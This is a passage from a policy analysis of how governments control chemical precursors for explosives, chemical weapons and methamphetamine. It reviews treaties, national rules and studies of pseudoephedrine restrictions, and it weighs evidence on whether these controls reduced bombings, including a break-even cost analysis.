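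In Canada, a seller of a listed chemical must first apply to the government and name every place where it will store or sell the product. Sellers of ammonium nitrate must also submit a security plan and a yearly inventory. The buyer needs no permission but must show photo identification and say what the chemical is for. These rules for buyers closely resemble Britain's Arsenic Act of 1851 and share its weakness, which is that buyers can lie about why they want the chemical. The main difference is that the Canadian government knows who the sellers are and can inspect them. Its inspectors reported finding fewer failings over time.

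Singapore was the strictest of the three. Nobody may possess a listed precursor above the legal concentration without a licence for that chemical. Applicants undergo a background check and must show they know how to handle the chemical, and hobbyists face much the same checks as importers. In 2007 the government moved 15 substances from its pollution law to its arms and explosives law, which suggests it had come to see them mainly as a security problem.

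The National Academies could not tell how much any of these systems had reduced terrorism. Australia, for example, passed several other counter-terrorism laws around the same time as its code.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

For chemical weapons, governments have built a worldwide system of supplier checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has more than 190 member countries. It bans chemical weapons and lists the chemicals most relevant to making them in three schedules, based on how dangerous each chemical is and how much lawful industry needs it.

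Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close precursors with almost no peaceful use. A country may make only small amounts of these, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses on a modest scale, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in large commercial quantities.

A company that makes more than a threshold amount of a scheduled chemical must declare it to its own government each year. Companies that process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals must too. The government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit some plants to check that their work matches the declarations and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Thresholds are lowest for the most dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals they run to tens of tonnes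 a year, so a small workshop making them would never have to declare anything.

Governments also report imports and exports. If one country declares exporting much more of a chemical to a neighbour than the neighbour declares receiving, the organisation can ask why. Many mismatches arise because countries count differently, so a discrepancy is usually a reason to check the paperwork.

Exports to the few countries outside the treaty face tighter limits. Members may not send them Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, apart from some weak mixtures and consumer goods. Before one of these countries can receive a Schedule 3 chemical, its government must certify that the buyers will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate names the final users and states the amounts and uses. It works like the end-user declaration that a metal-plating firm gives a European supplier,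 except that a government signs it, which adds little protection if that government wants the weapon itself.

The treaty's members have also agreed that consumer goods in retail packaging do not need these certificates. A weapons programme is unlikely to buy chemicals in thousands of small packets, and the paperwork would burden ordinary trade.

### Export controls and Aum Shinrikyo

Some governments began controlling exports before the treaty existed. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement, started in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and investigators found that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients from Western firms. Just over 40 countries and the EU now take part. They agree on a common list of precursors and equipment, and each requires its exporters to get a licence before shipping anything on it.

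When one member refuses an export for security reasons, it tells the others, which are then expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. A buyer therefore cannot simply try the next country. European sellers of explosives precursors had no comparable system for telling each other about private customers they had turned away. Sharing refusals is much easier among about 40 governments that handle large industrial orders than among tens of thousands of shops.

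Export controls do not apply to sales within a country. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through companies it controlled, which looked to suppliers like ordinary business customers. The group used the chemicals to make the nerve agent sarin, and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in June 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin.

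The treaty would have given the police grounds to act earlier, because its members must make it a crime for anyone on their territory to produce chemical weapons. The police had found traces of the nerve agent near the group's compound months before the subway attack. It is less clear that declarations would have exposed the purchases. People running a secret weapons plant would not declare it, and an honest supplier's annual total does not show that one of its customers is a front company. Someone would have had to ask why that customer needed the chemicals, the kind of know-your-customer check that the treaty leaves to each country.

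### How far the treaty reaches private conduct

The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for a prohibited purpose, not only the chemicals listed in its schedules, so governments don't have to predict every substance an attacker might choose. When the United States wrote the treaty into its criminal law in 1998, it copied this definition and applied it to individuals. Read literally, the law could cover a household product that one neighbour used against another.

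The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her friend's unborn child. She took one toxic chemical from her employer and ordered another from Amazon, then spread them on the friend's car door, letterbox and door handle, hoping to give the friend a rash. The friend noticed the chemicals almost every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors set up cameras and recorded Bond at the letterbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

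All nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that if Congress had wanted a treaty about war and terrorism to cover local assaults, which the states already punish, it would have said so clearly. He warned that the government's reading would create a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". The other three thought that the law did cover Bond but that Congress had no power to pass such a law. Because the majority narrowed the statute without striking it down, the federal government can still use it against a terrorist or an assassin.

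The decision limits when the United States can punish someone under the criminal law that implements the treaty. It does not affect what people can buy, because that law never required shops to check their customers. Bond got her chemicals from a laboratory and a website, and the authorities identified her only after her victim complained.

### Watching shipments

Customs officers can look for explosives precursors in transit without checking shops. Project Global Shield, the source of the tip before the Oslo attack, began in November 2010 as a six-month trial covering 14 chemicals. The World Customs Organization led it with Interpol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and American immigration and customs officials. Each country named a contact point to report on shipments every month, and officers could warn one another through a shared online system. The organisation later made the project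 long-term.

According to the National Academies, the project led to seizures of 40 to 100 tons of precursors a year from 2011 to 2014. In 2015 the total rose to about 544 tons, mostly because local agencies kept up their efforts along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. About 487 tons of that was ammonium nitrate and urea, both fertilisers. Higher seizures don't necessarily mean that less got through, because they also rise when smugglers send more. Still, officers removed a large amount of material from a region where bombers regularly used fertiliser, without recording ordinary farmers' purchases.

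Customs checks are less suited to parcels. The European Commission reported that large consignments of products such as fertiliser are relatively easy to identify, while small packages of other precursors are harder to intercept. Customs officers would probably miss one bottle among thousands of online orders.

### Bulk stocks and single bottles

Supplier checks work best when a few firms make a chemical and sell it in bulk to other firms. Inspectors can then know every plant, and a missing tonne shows up in the accounts. An unusual customer stands out among a few dozen regular ones. Most Schedule 2 chemicals fit this description, as does dynamite. Ordinary users lose almost nothing, because they had little reason to buy these products.

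Stock records are much less useful once a chemical reaches the shops. They can reveal a theft, but not a sale to a bomber, because the shop has been paid and no stock is missing. To stop that sale, a government must regulate the buyer or the product. This is why Canada asks for identification, Singapore requires a licence, and Congress told DHS to vet people who buy ammonium nitrate, even though the site standards already covered it in storage.

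Guarding bulk stocks still matters because the largest bombs need the most material. It can make a truck bomb harder to build, but does little to prevent a bomb small enough to carry. Protection of bulk stocks can also have gaps between regulators' responsibilities. The National Academies found that the site standards covered calcium ammonium nitrate, a related fertiliser, in a warehouse, but that the Department of Transportation did not regulate it as hazardous on the road.

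Manufacturers can also affect retail sales by changing what they supply. After the first EU restrictions, the European Commission reported that some manufacturers had voluntarily stopped making the chemicals, and that businesses in the supply chain had reported no significant disruption or losses.

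## What did registering buyers of cold medicine achieve?

Researchers can measure the effects of controls on drug ingredients better than those of controls on explosives, because police find thousands of illegal drug laboratories and very few bomb factories. The best-studied ingredient is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines that people can also turn into methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant. The United States first regulated wholesalers and later registered buyers, and two states required a prescription. The rules for shoppers closed many home laboratories, but there is little evidence that these rules reduced methamphetamine use.

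### The 1995 supply cut

In mid-1995 American authorities shut down a business that was diverting ingredients to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the sudden shortage that followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

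The market soon recovered. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of 26 studies, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report that prices stayed high for only four months, and that purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

A general decline in drug use can't explain these results, because hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change. But a federal law on tablets containing ephedrine, a closely related precursor, also took effect in 1995. Other researchers credit that law with a 48 per cent fall in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California. This may be largely the same fall that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the closure.

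Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, called the operation possibly the greatest success of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They thought it worked because so few suppliers provided the ingredients, and doubted it would work as well for drugs with more scattered sources.

### From wholesalers to shoppers

Federal laws of 1996 and 2000 tightened the rules on cold medicine sales but exempted tablets in blister packs, and methamphetamine producers turned to the exempt products. By 2004 police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents a year, including dump sites and abandoned equipment, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

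That year Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, ask for photo identification and log every sale. More than 30 other states passed laws on retail sales by November 2005. Congress then set a national minimum standard with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers must show identification, enter their name and address in a logbook, and sign it. The seller checks the entry and records the product and quantity. The law also limits how much each customer may buy in a day or a month.

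The Act created a register of buyers and capped their purchases. Unlike buyers of arsenic in 1851, they do not have to state a purpose or find someone to vouch for them.

### Fewer laboratories, but no less drug use

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, examined the rules that 35 states adopted between 2004 and 2006. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare changes in a state that had just adopted rules with changes over the same months in states that had not. The number of laboratories had already started to fall nationally before the states acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the rules' effect.

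The rules reduced the number of laboratories by an estimated 36 per cent, or about five a month in an average state. The number fell by about a third among the smallest laboratories, about half among mid-sized ones and 22 per cent among the largest, though the drop among the largest could have been chance. Total production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

These figures count only laboratories that police discovered. Dobkin and colleagues noted that some police departments had visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logbooks, which may have made laboratories easier to find. If so, the actual number of laboratories fell by more than 36 per cent.

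Even so, people seem to have used as much methamphetamine as before. The researchers found no decline in use when they checked workplace drug tests, which mostly reflect users who can hold down a job, or hospital records, which are more likely to reflect heavy users. They also found no increase in price and no change in drug arrests, and purity may have risen slightly.

Imports are the most likely explanation. The DEA estimated that all but the largest American laboratories supplied only about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine used in the country in 2004. A later study by Freylejer and Orr (2023), included in Giommoni and colleagues' review, estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, the share of imports rose from about 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. Unlike Dobkin and colleagues,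 Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose, by 30 to 55 per cent depending on the area. They estimated that prices would have risen roughly three to six times as much without the extra imports.

Closing laboratories was still valuable because they catch fire, explode and contaminate homes. Police reported that laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011.

### Blocking sales electronically

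A pharmacist can't see from a paper logbook what a customer has bought at other shops. Several states therefore linked their pharmacies to a central database. The pharmacist enters the customer's details, and the system adds up recent purchases and displays an instruction to refuse the sale if it would put the customer over the limit. By December 2012, 19 states had such a system. Seventeen of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange, which manufacturers of the medicine pay for and which also counts purchases in other member states.

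In 2011 the exchange recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked 435,406 others, just under 3 per cent of all attempts. Tennessee Comptroller (2014) put the share blocked in that state at 2 per cent in 2012.

The system enforced the limits, but laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest:

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
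|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

According to GAO, the main reasons were that producers had found a simpler way to make small batches and had recruited other people to buy the medicine for them. The limit applies to each buyer, so ten people can buy ten times as much as one. Boxes that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100 on the illegal market, which gave people a reason to take part. Some buyers also used false identification, which made the records less reliable as evidence.

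Incidents rose across the country in those years and might have risen even more without tracking, so the table doesn't prove that tracking had no effect. But between 2007 and 2010 the national total roughly doubled, while the total in each of these states more than tripled.

Blocking sales also made some investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that let a customer exceed the limit and then alerted the police, who could use the offence to seek a search warrant. Once the database blocked such sales, no offence took place, and police lost the lead and the grounds for a warrant. But blocking also spared customers who had lost count of their purchases the risk of a police investigation.

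### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon required a prescription from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. A prescription is much like a licence. If the requirement worked, laboratories should have become rarer when it began and perhaps more common after it ended.

Mississippi's methamphetamine lab incidents fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. Oregon's had already fallen by nearly 63 per cent between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, and continued to fall afterwards.

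However, incidents fell by similar amounts in neighbouring states without the rule. Between 2005 and 2011 they fell by 76 per cent in California and 94 per cent in Washington state. In Arkansas and Louisiana they fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011. Part of the drop in 2011 may reflect less reporting, because the DEA paid to clean up laboratories that police reported, and when its money ran out for much of that year, police had less reason to report them.

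Studies disagree about whether Oregon's prescription rule reduced methamphetamine laboratory incidents. GAO adjusted for factors such as region, policing and distance from Mexico, and found that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90 per cent. An earlier study, which Giommoni and colleagues classify as showing no effect, attributed the decline to Oregon's 2005 rules for shops and suggested that too few laboratories remained in 2006 for the prescription rule to make much difference.

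The evidence from Mississippi is stronger. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted mix of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the law. In the published version of their study, they estimated that the law reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 77 per cent, up from 65 per cent in an earlier draft. They found no effect on the drug's price and concluded that production may have moved out of state.

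Incidents across Missouri rose by nearly 7 per cent between 2010 and 2011, but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most of the towns and counties that required prescriptions were. The whole state faced the same shortage of federal clean-up money, so the shortage can't easily explain the difference.

Some buyers crossed the state line. People with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states in less than a year, and people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 over a period that varied by state. These buyers probably included people with colds and people supplying laboratories. Arkansas and Alabama responded with restrictions on sales to visitors from states such as Mississippi.

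### After the prescription rules ended

Both states dropped the prescription requirement in January 2022 and again allowed pseudoephedrine to be sold from behind the counter. In Oregon, buyers show identification and pharmacies track sales electronically, according to the Oregon Legislature's *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*. The Oregon House passed the bill 54 to 4. Bill Post, who managed the bill on the floor, said the old law had worked and that the number of laboratories had fallen "to almost nothing", according to The Bulletin's *Prescription would no longer be needed for pseudoephedrine* (2021).

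Supporters of repeal could point out that methamphetamine now came from elsewhere. Mississippi state senator Joey Fillingane said agents were seeing more of it smuggled from abroad, according to the Associated Press. A sheriff who had helped draft Mississippi's rule still considered it a success. He told the local newspaper that the rule was meant to get rid of laboratories and was never expected to end methamphetamine use (The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022)).

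In Oregon, Rob Bovett, who opposed repeal, warned that laboratories could return. The Washington Examiner's *Oregon bill would legalize over the counter ephedrine* quoted his warning and gave figures showing that drug use had little to do with laboratories by then. The authorities seized only nine laboratories in 2014, 95 per cent fewer than in 2005, but methamphetamine deaths had risen over the previous 15 years.

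So far there is no sign that laboratories have come back in large numbers. About 18 months after the repeal, the *2024 Threat Assessment* (2023) from Oregon-Idaho HIDTA, a federally funded anti-drug programme, described methamphetamine as plentiful, pure and cheap. Its summary of the main threats mentions traffickers with links to Mexico but not local laboratories. This is weak evidence, because a proper test would compare the change in the number of laboratories after repeal with the change in other states over the same period. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 37 measures, but none was a repeal.

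Even a proper comparison might not show whether the prescription rule worked in its early years. Few people have a reason to make methamphetamine at home when the imported drug is cheap, so laboratories might stay rare with or without the rule. Mississippi's legislature renewed non-prescription sales in April 2025 but will have to return to the question because the law expires in July 2029, according to the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025).

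### Production moves abroad

Mexico tightened its own controls from 2005 and banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. The largest effects followed the 2007 closure of a pharmaceutical company that was supplying the illegal trade. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell 45 per cent. Mexico's prescription requirement, introduced later in 2007, had no measurable effect.

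Producers adapted by making methamphetamine without pseudoephedrine. After Mexico introduced its controls, much less of the methamphetamine tested in American laboratories was of the type usually made from pseudoephedrine. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* describes cartels making the drug in Mexico. A pharmacy logbook in Oregon has no effect on producers who are in another country and no longer need the medicine.

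Of the 37 measures that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, most of them aimed at methamphetamine, 14 were effective:

| Target of the measure | Measures studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closing a rogue company | 2 | 2 |

Action against suppliers did better in the count, but the count is only a rough guide. It weights short-lived and lasting successes equally, and the successful state rules on shops mostly reduced the number of laboratories, not drug use. Measures tended to fail when they covered chemicals that producers were not using, when they affected only small producers, or when suppliers found new sources or routes.

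Some retail rules may also have strengthened larger criminal groups. The Czech Republic restricted sales of cold medicine in 2009, when most of its methamphetamine producers were small. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or poisonings, but found that organised crime had become more involved.

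### The cost to people with colds

In the first seven months of 2012, the American exchange recorded 18.7 million purchases in 17 states. Nearly all the buyers got their medicine but lost some privacy. Police can search the records online, run reports on a person or a pharmacy, and request an email alert whenever a particular person buys the medicine. A Tennessee task force used an alert to trace medicine from a suspect to a producer in Mississippi.

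The exchange also blocked 500,031 sales in those seven months. Some of the customers were probably buying for laboratories, but others may have been parents with several sick children, since the limit applies to each buyer, not each patient. GAO did not report how many refusals were mistakes, or count how many people with colds the police had investigated or prosecuted for buying too much. Under the older systems in Indiana and Tennessee, though, exceeding the limit was enough to make someone a suspect.

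Requiring prescriptions restricted access much more than registering buyers did. In Mississippi, sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine products fell from about 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, not counting Walmart. Sales of the main alternative, phenylephrine, fell slightly instead of rising. Some of the half a million fewer packs had probably been going to methamphetamine laboratories, and some people may have switched to other remedies or gone without, but nobody knows how much of the fall each explains.

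Patients could sometimes get a prescription by telephone instead of visiting a doctor, and pharmacy regulators in both states heard few complaints. But nobody had surveyed patients there, and people without insurance probably paid the most. Prescriptions did not protect privacy either, because both states recorded them in a database that doctors and pharmacists could search. Repeal therefore made the medicine easier to get, but purchases were still recorded.

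Manufacturers had a commercial interest in this choice. Their trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, had long opposed prescription rules and celebrated Oregon's repeal as a victory for consumers (CHPA (2021)). Its members paid for the tracking system, which gave states a free alternative that kept the medicine on sale without a prescription.

### Europe's proposal on drug precursors

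The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 deals mainly with trade between businesses. The EU currently lists individual chemicals and sets strict conditions on trading them. According to *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), this approach has struggled to keep up with changes in drug markets. The Commission wants a system that adapts faster and involves less paperwork for companies and national authorities.

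Part of the problem is designer precursors, which producers use because they do the same job as listed chemicals but are not yet listed themselves. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) considers new ways of listing chemicals to deal with them, a special licence for anyone with a lawful use, and digital checks on customers. Meanwhile, the EU has kept adding chemicals to the existing list. Controls on nine more took effect in September 2026, and when they were announced, the EU's drugs agency said that illegal production within the EU was still growing (EUDA (2026)).

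Officials estimated that the proposal could cut the supply of precursor material to illegal producers by 60 per cent. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, asked them to justify that figure. It also questioned how reliably they could judge whether the measures were proportionate when the effects on health and crime were so unclear. The American evidence supports the Board's doubts, since state rules cut production capacity by about a quarter without a detectable change in drug use.

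The consultation may also have missed some of the costs. The Commission's consultants interviewed 25 national authorities and 50 businesses, trade bodies and research bodies, but civil society groups working on drugs declined, saying they knew too little about the technical details. Online marketplaces, which would have to make new checks under the draft rules, also declined.

### From drug makers to bombers

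A purchase limit works against people who need to keep buying. Someone who makes methamphetamine needs new supplies for every batch, and each purchase is another chance for the database to block the sale or for police to notice a pattern. A bomber may need to buy only once, and if that purchase is within the limit, the system records it like any of the millions of other sales.

Linked records would be more useful against a bomber who gathers ingredients from several shops, because the database could block any purchase that took the total over the limit. Drug makers ask other people to buy for them, and can offer a share of the profits or some of the drug in return. A bomber could also ask others to buy, but each of them might become suspicious and call the police.

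Retail controls might also work better against bombers than they did against methamphetamine use. When home laboratories closed, users bought imported methamphetamine instead, so drug use hardly changed. An attacker working alone usually has no such supplier and depends on what the shops sell. Stopping that person from buying a precursor could prevent the bombing, unless the attacker switches to another chemical or weapon.

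## Did the controls reduce bombings?

European restrictions on precursors made some chemicals harder for the public to buy, but it is unclear whether they made bombings rarer. In 2018 the European Commission evaluated the EU's first precursor law and found fewer restricted products on sale and, in some countries, fewer police cases. But attacks involving homemade explosives killed at least 195 people and injured more than 1,000 between November 2015 and May 2017, when the law was already in force.

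### The evaluation of 2018

The clearest change was in the public's access to restricted chemicals. Twelve national authorities, or 70 per cent of those that sent the European Commission an assessment, said the chemicals had become noticeably less available. A country that regularly sent inspectors to pose as customers reported the same. The value of production still rose for every restricted chemical except nitromethane, as one would expect, since the law let professional users keep buying them.

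The evidence conflicts on whether restricted chemicals were still easy to buy online. The Commission concluded that they were, but a supporting study found almost none at the large online retailers it checked. The study covered too few retailers to settle the matter.

In its evaluation, the European Commission mentioned falling police cases in several countries but gave a figure for only one, where yearly cases involving precursors fell by a third. Sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases in those years, which should have led police to more cases, so the fall is encouraging. But some of the cases may have involved people experimenting with chemicals as a hobby. The Commission did not name the country, say how many cases there were, or show whether the number was already falling before the law.

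The figure of 195 deaths appears to include everyone who died in the attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester and the German town of Ansbach. Gunmen shot most of the 130 victims in Paris, so bombs caused well under half of the total. Still, investigators found that in several cases terrorists had obtained restricted or reportable precursors legally, or at least without stealing them. The law failed to stop those people, but it may have prevented other attacks, which a death toll cannot show.

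### Why attack figures settle so little

The Paris attacks came only 14 months after the restrictions began to apply, and some countries were slow to implement them. In Britain, private owners could keep restricted chemicals they already had until March 2016, according to the Home Office. Romania's parliament did not pass the law it needed to comply until February 2018, the last month the evaluation covered. The attacks of 2015 and 2016 therefore tested the law when it was only partly in effect.

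The timing of controls also distorts comparisons of attacks before and after. Bombings in the EU became less frequent from the late 1990s until 2012 and then increased, so the restrictions came during an upturn and a simple comparison would make them look harmful. In other cases, the timing makes controls look more effective than they are. The National Academies noted that pressure for new rules often follows a crisis. If a government acts after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever it does.

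Many other things changed at the same time, including policing, border checks and the strength of the groups behind the attacks. The European Commission acknowledged that its law was only one part of the effort against terrorism, so it looked for signs that the law had contributed and did not try to measure how many attacks it had prevented. Much of the information on which chemicals attackers had used was classified, and the public record was incomplete for recent cases. The National Academies called the European evidence "preliminary".

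The British Home Office planned to use an easier measure, the number of calls about chemicals to the anti-terrorism hotline, which was then about four a month. It proposed to compare these calls, and how many led to further action, before and after the new rules. This would show whether shops were reporting more, but not whether fewer people were building bombs.

A comparison group, like the one researchers had when they studied American rules on cold medicine, would help most. Rules also differed between European countries, but an attacker can buy chemicals in one country, build a bomb in a second and use it in a third. The Paris attackers made their explosive vests in Brussels, so a study that sorted attacks by location would count those bombs against French rules, though Belgian rules may have mattered more. Countries that feared attacks were also more likely to have strict rules already,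 which could make strict rules look like a cause of terrorism.

Newer figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, are no easier to interpret. Member states reported 120 terrorist attacks in 2023, according to Euronews' *How many terrorist attacks did the EU record in 2024?* (2025). In 2024 they reported 58, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025). The EU's main precursor law had not changed, so the count can fall by about half for other reasons.

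The total fell again in 2025, but Europol warned against concluding that the threat had diminished, according to a summary in World Border Congress' *Climate Migration and Natural Disaster Response*. *Here is the full report*, an online post that reproduces part of Europol's latest report, gives 24 jihadist attacks in both 2024 and 2025, with completed attacks rising from six to nine. The jihadist attacks in 2025 killed five people and injured 81.

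These totals include both completed attacks and foiled plots, with any weapon. About 40 per cent of the EU's terrorist attacks in 2015 and 2016 involved explosives. If that share rises, bombings can increase while the total falls, so a test of the precursor law would need a separate count of attacks with homemade explosives.

### Substitution in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has controlled bomb ingredients for much longer than the EU has. Since the 1970s its laws have barred anyone from supplying certain substances to a person or business without a licence, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025). These rules are stricter than the EU's in that professional users also need a licence.

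Even so, the Provisional IRA, the largest republican paramilitary group, kept bombing. The National Academies concluded that because the authorities focused on individual chemicals, the group could change its methods and cause as much damage as before. Strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser became subject to licensing in 1972, but in 1996 the security minister, Sir John Wheeler, said that fertiliser based on the same chemical was still the most common bomb ingredient. He added in the same written answer, UK Parliament's *Terrorist bombs*, that the Irish Republic had broadly equivalent rules, so the group could not buy the fertiliser freely across the border.

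The Provisional IRA would have been hard to stop with any control on ingredients, because it had experienced bomb-makers, money, and years to experiment. A lone attacker who follows instructions from the internet may be unable to adapt when one ingredient is missing. The Northern Irish experience is therefore good evidence that an organised group can get round a narrow control, but weaker evidence about the people European police now worry about. The controls may also have made the group's work slower or riskier without reducing the damage.

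Bombings became much rarer after the ceasefires of the 1990s and the peace agreement of 1998. The fertiliser rules had been in force for more than 20 years by then, so politics is a far more likely explanation for the decline than the rules are. Small groups still make bombs. Westminster Brief's *Dunmurry Police Station Attack* reports that on 30 March 2026 two masked men forced a food delivery driver to take a bomb to a police station in Lurgan, where bomb disposal officers dealt with it.

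The National Academies concluded from cases like this that governments should control several chemicals together. They sorted 28 precursors into three priority groups by whether a chemical suits both large and small bombs, whether bombers have used it before, and whether it works without other specific chemicals, and they put ten in the top group. They advised governments to review the groups regularly because a low-priority chemical could quickly become a serious threat.

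Controlling more chemicals leaves an attacker fewer alternatives, but each addition affects another set of gardeners, cleaners or hobbyists. Governments also tend to learn from attacks which chemicals they need to add. Britain's longer 2023 list resulted from a review that followed the 2017 bombings in Manchester and at Parsons Green station in London, according to the Northern Ireland Office. Similarly, in one attack before the EU's 2018 evaluation, the bombers used only products that the EU's ban did not cover.

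### Afghanistan's fertiliser ban

In Afghanistan, buyers switching to another supplier was a bigger problem. The government banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, when roadside bombs were killing many soldiers and civilians. Five years later, officers working with Project Global Shield, the customs operation, were still seizing large amounts of fertiliser along the border with Pakistan. The ban had evidently not removed the demand, and a national ban has little effect on suppliers in a neighbouring country.

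Despite the smuggling that the seizures revealed, the ban may have left bombers with less material than they would have obtained from open sale in Afghan markets, because smuggling costs money and exposes people to arrest. To estimate the ban's effect, analysts would need to know how much got through and to account for changes in the fighting, since the number of roadside bombs depends heavily on how many troops are on the roads.

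### Displacement to other weapons

Attackers who cannot get precursors may use another kind of explosive or attack without explosives. The bombers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 used the kind of powder found in fireworks, which a ban on precursors would not have covered. They killed three people and injured more than 260. The National Academies also pointed to knife, gun and vehicle attacks on pedestrians and shoppers in the United States and Europe.

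These attacks show that alternatives exist, but not that controls on chemicals led anyone to choose them. For example, the controls did not displace an attacker who always meant to use a knife. To measure displacement, researchers would need evidence of what attackers planned before they ran into a control, such as interviews, diaries or court records.

Events in Spain in August 2017 suggest what attackers may do when they lose access to explosives. A group was making explosives in a house in Alcanar when the material went off by accident, killing two people. The next day, a member of the group drove a van into crowds in Barcelona and killed more than a dozen people. The group lost its explosives through an accident, but a successful control might also have left it without them. The van attack probably killed fewer people than the bombs would have.

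One benefit the Home Office expected from licensing was that attackers would switch to less harmful kinds of attack. Weaker ingredients may also cause more bombs to fail. The European Commission listed failed attacks in 2017 at Brussels Central station and Parsons Green, but the bombers' inexperience could explain those failures just as well as a shortage of good ingredients.

This reply is persuasive if the new weapon is usually less deadly, but a few exceptions can outweigh the gain. Suppose a ban diverts ten bombers who would each have killed eight people. If all ten use knives instead and kill two people each, the ban saves 60 lives. But in July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, more than twice as many as the Brussels bombers had killed four months earlier. If one of the ten kills that many with a lorry and the other nine use knives, 104 people die instead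 of 80.

### Break-even analysis

DHS used break-even analysis to work out how often its fertiliser rule would have to prevent a major attack to pay for itself. The same method can give the share of attacks a rule must prevent. Suppose a rule costs €50 million a year, and without it a country would suffer one attack every two years, each causing a loss of €500 million. The expected loss without the rule is €250 million a year, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents 20 per cent of attacks.

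In general, the share a rule must prevent is its yearly cost divided by the expected yearly loss without it. The result depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumptions | Share of bombings the rule must prevent |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% |
| Each attack causes a loss of €1 billion | 10% |
| The rule costs €100 million a year | 40% |
| One attack every ten years | 100% |
| Each prevented bombing leads to another attack with a loss of €100 million | 25% |

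The last row allows for displacement. Each prevented bombing saves €400 million instead of €500 million, so the rule has to prevent more bombings to pay for itself. If the replacement attacks were as harmful as the bombings, the rule could never pay for itself.

Published figures give a wide range for the share of losses from bombings that the EU's first law would have to prevent to cover its costs. The European Commission estimated that companies spent about €17 million a year on training staff and €232 million on reporting. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, put the cost of terrorist attacks with explosives in the EU at €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016. On these figures, the law would have to prevent about 37 per cent of the average annual loss. But the Home Office thought reporting would cost British businesses almost nothing. If that were true across Europe,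 training would be the main cost and the law would have to prevent less than 3 per cent.

The estimate for reporting is doubtful because only 24 of the 273 companies and trade bodies approached for the evaluation's survey replied, and few of those that did were retailers. The figures for losses come from attacks that took place while the law was in force, but a break-even calculation needs the loss that would have occurred without it. If the law was already preventing some attacks, that loss was higher, and the 37 per cent threshold falls to about 27 per cent. Working out the right threshold therefore requires some idea of how well the law works, which nobody knows.

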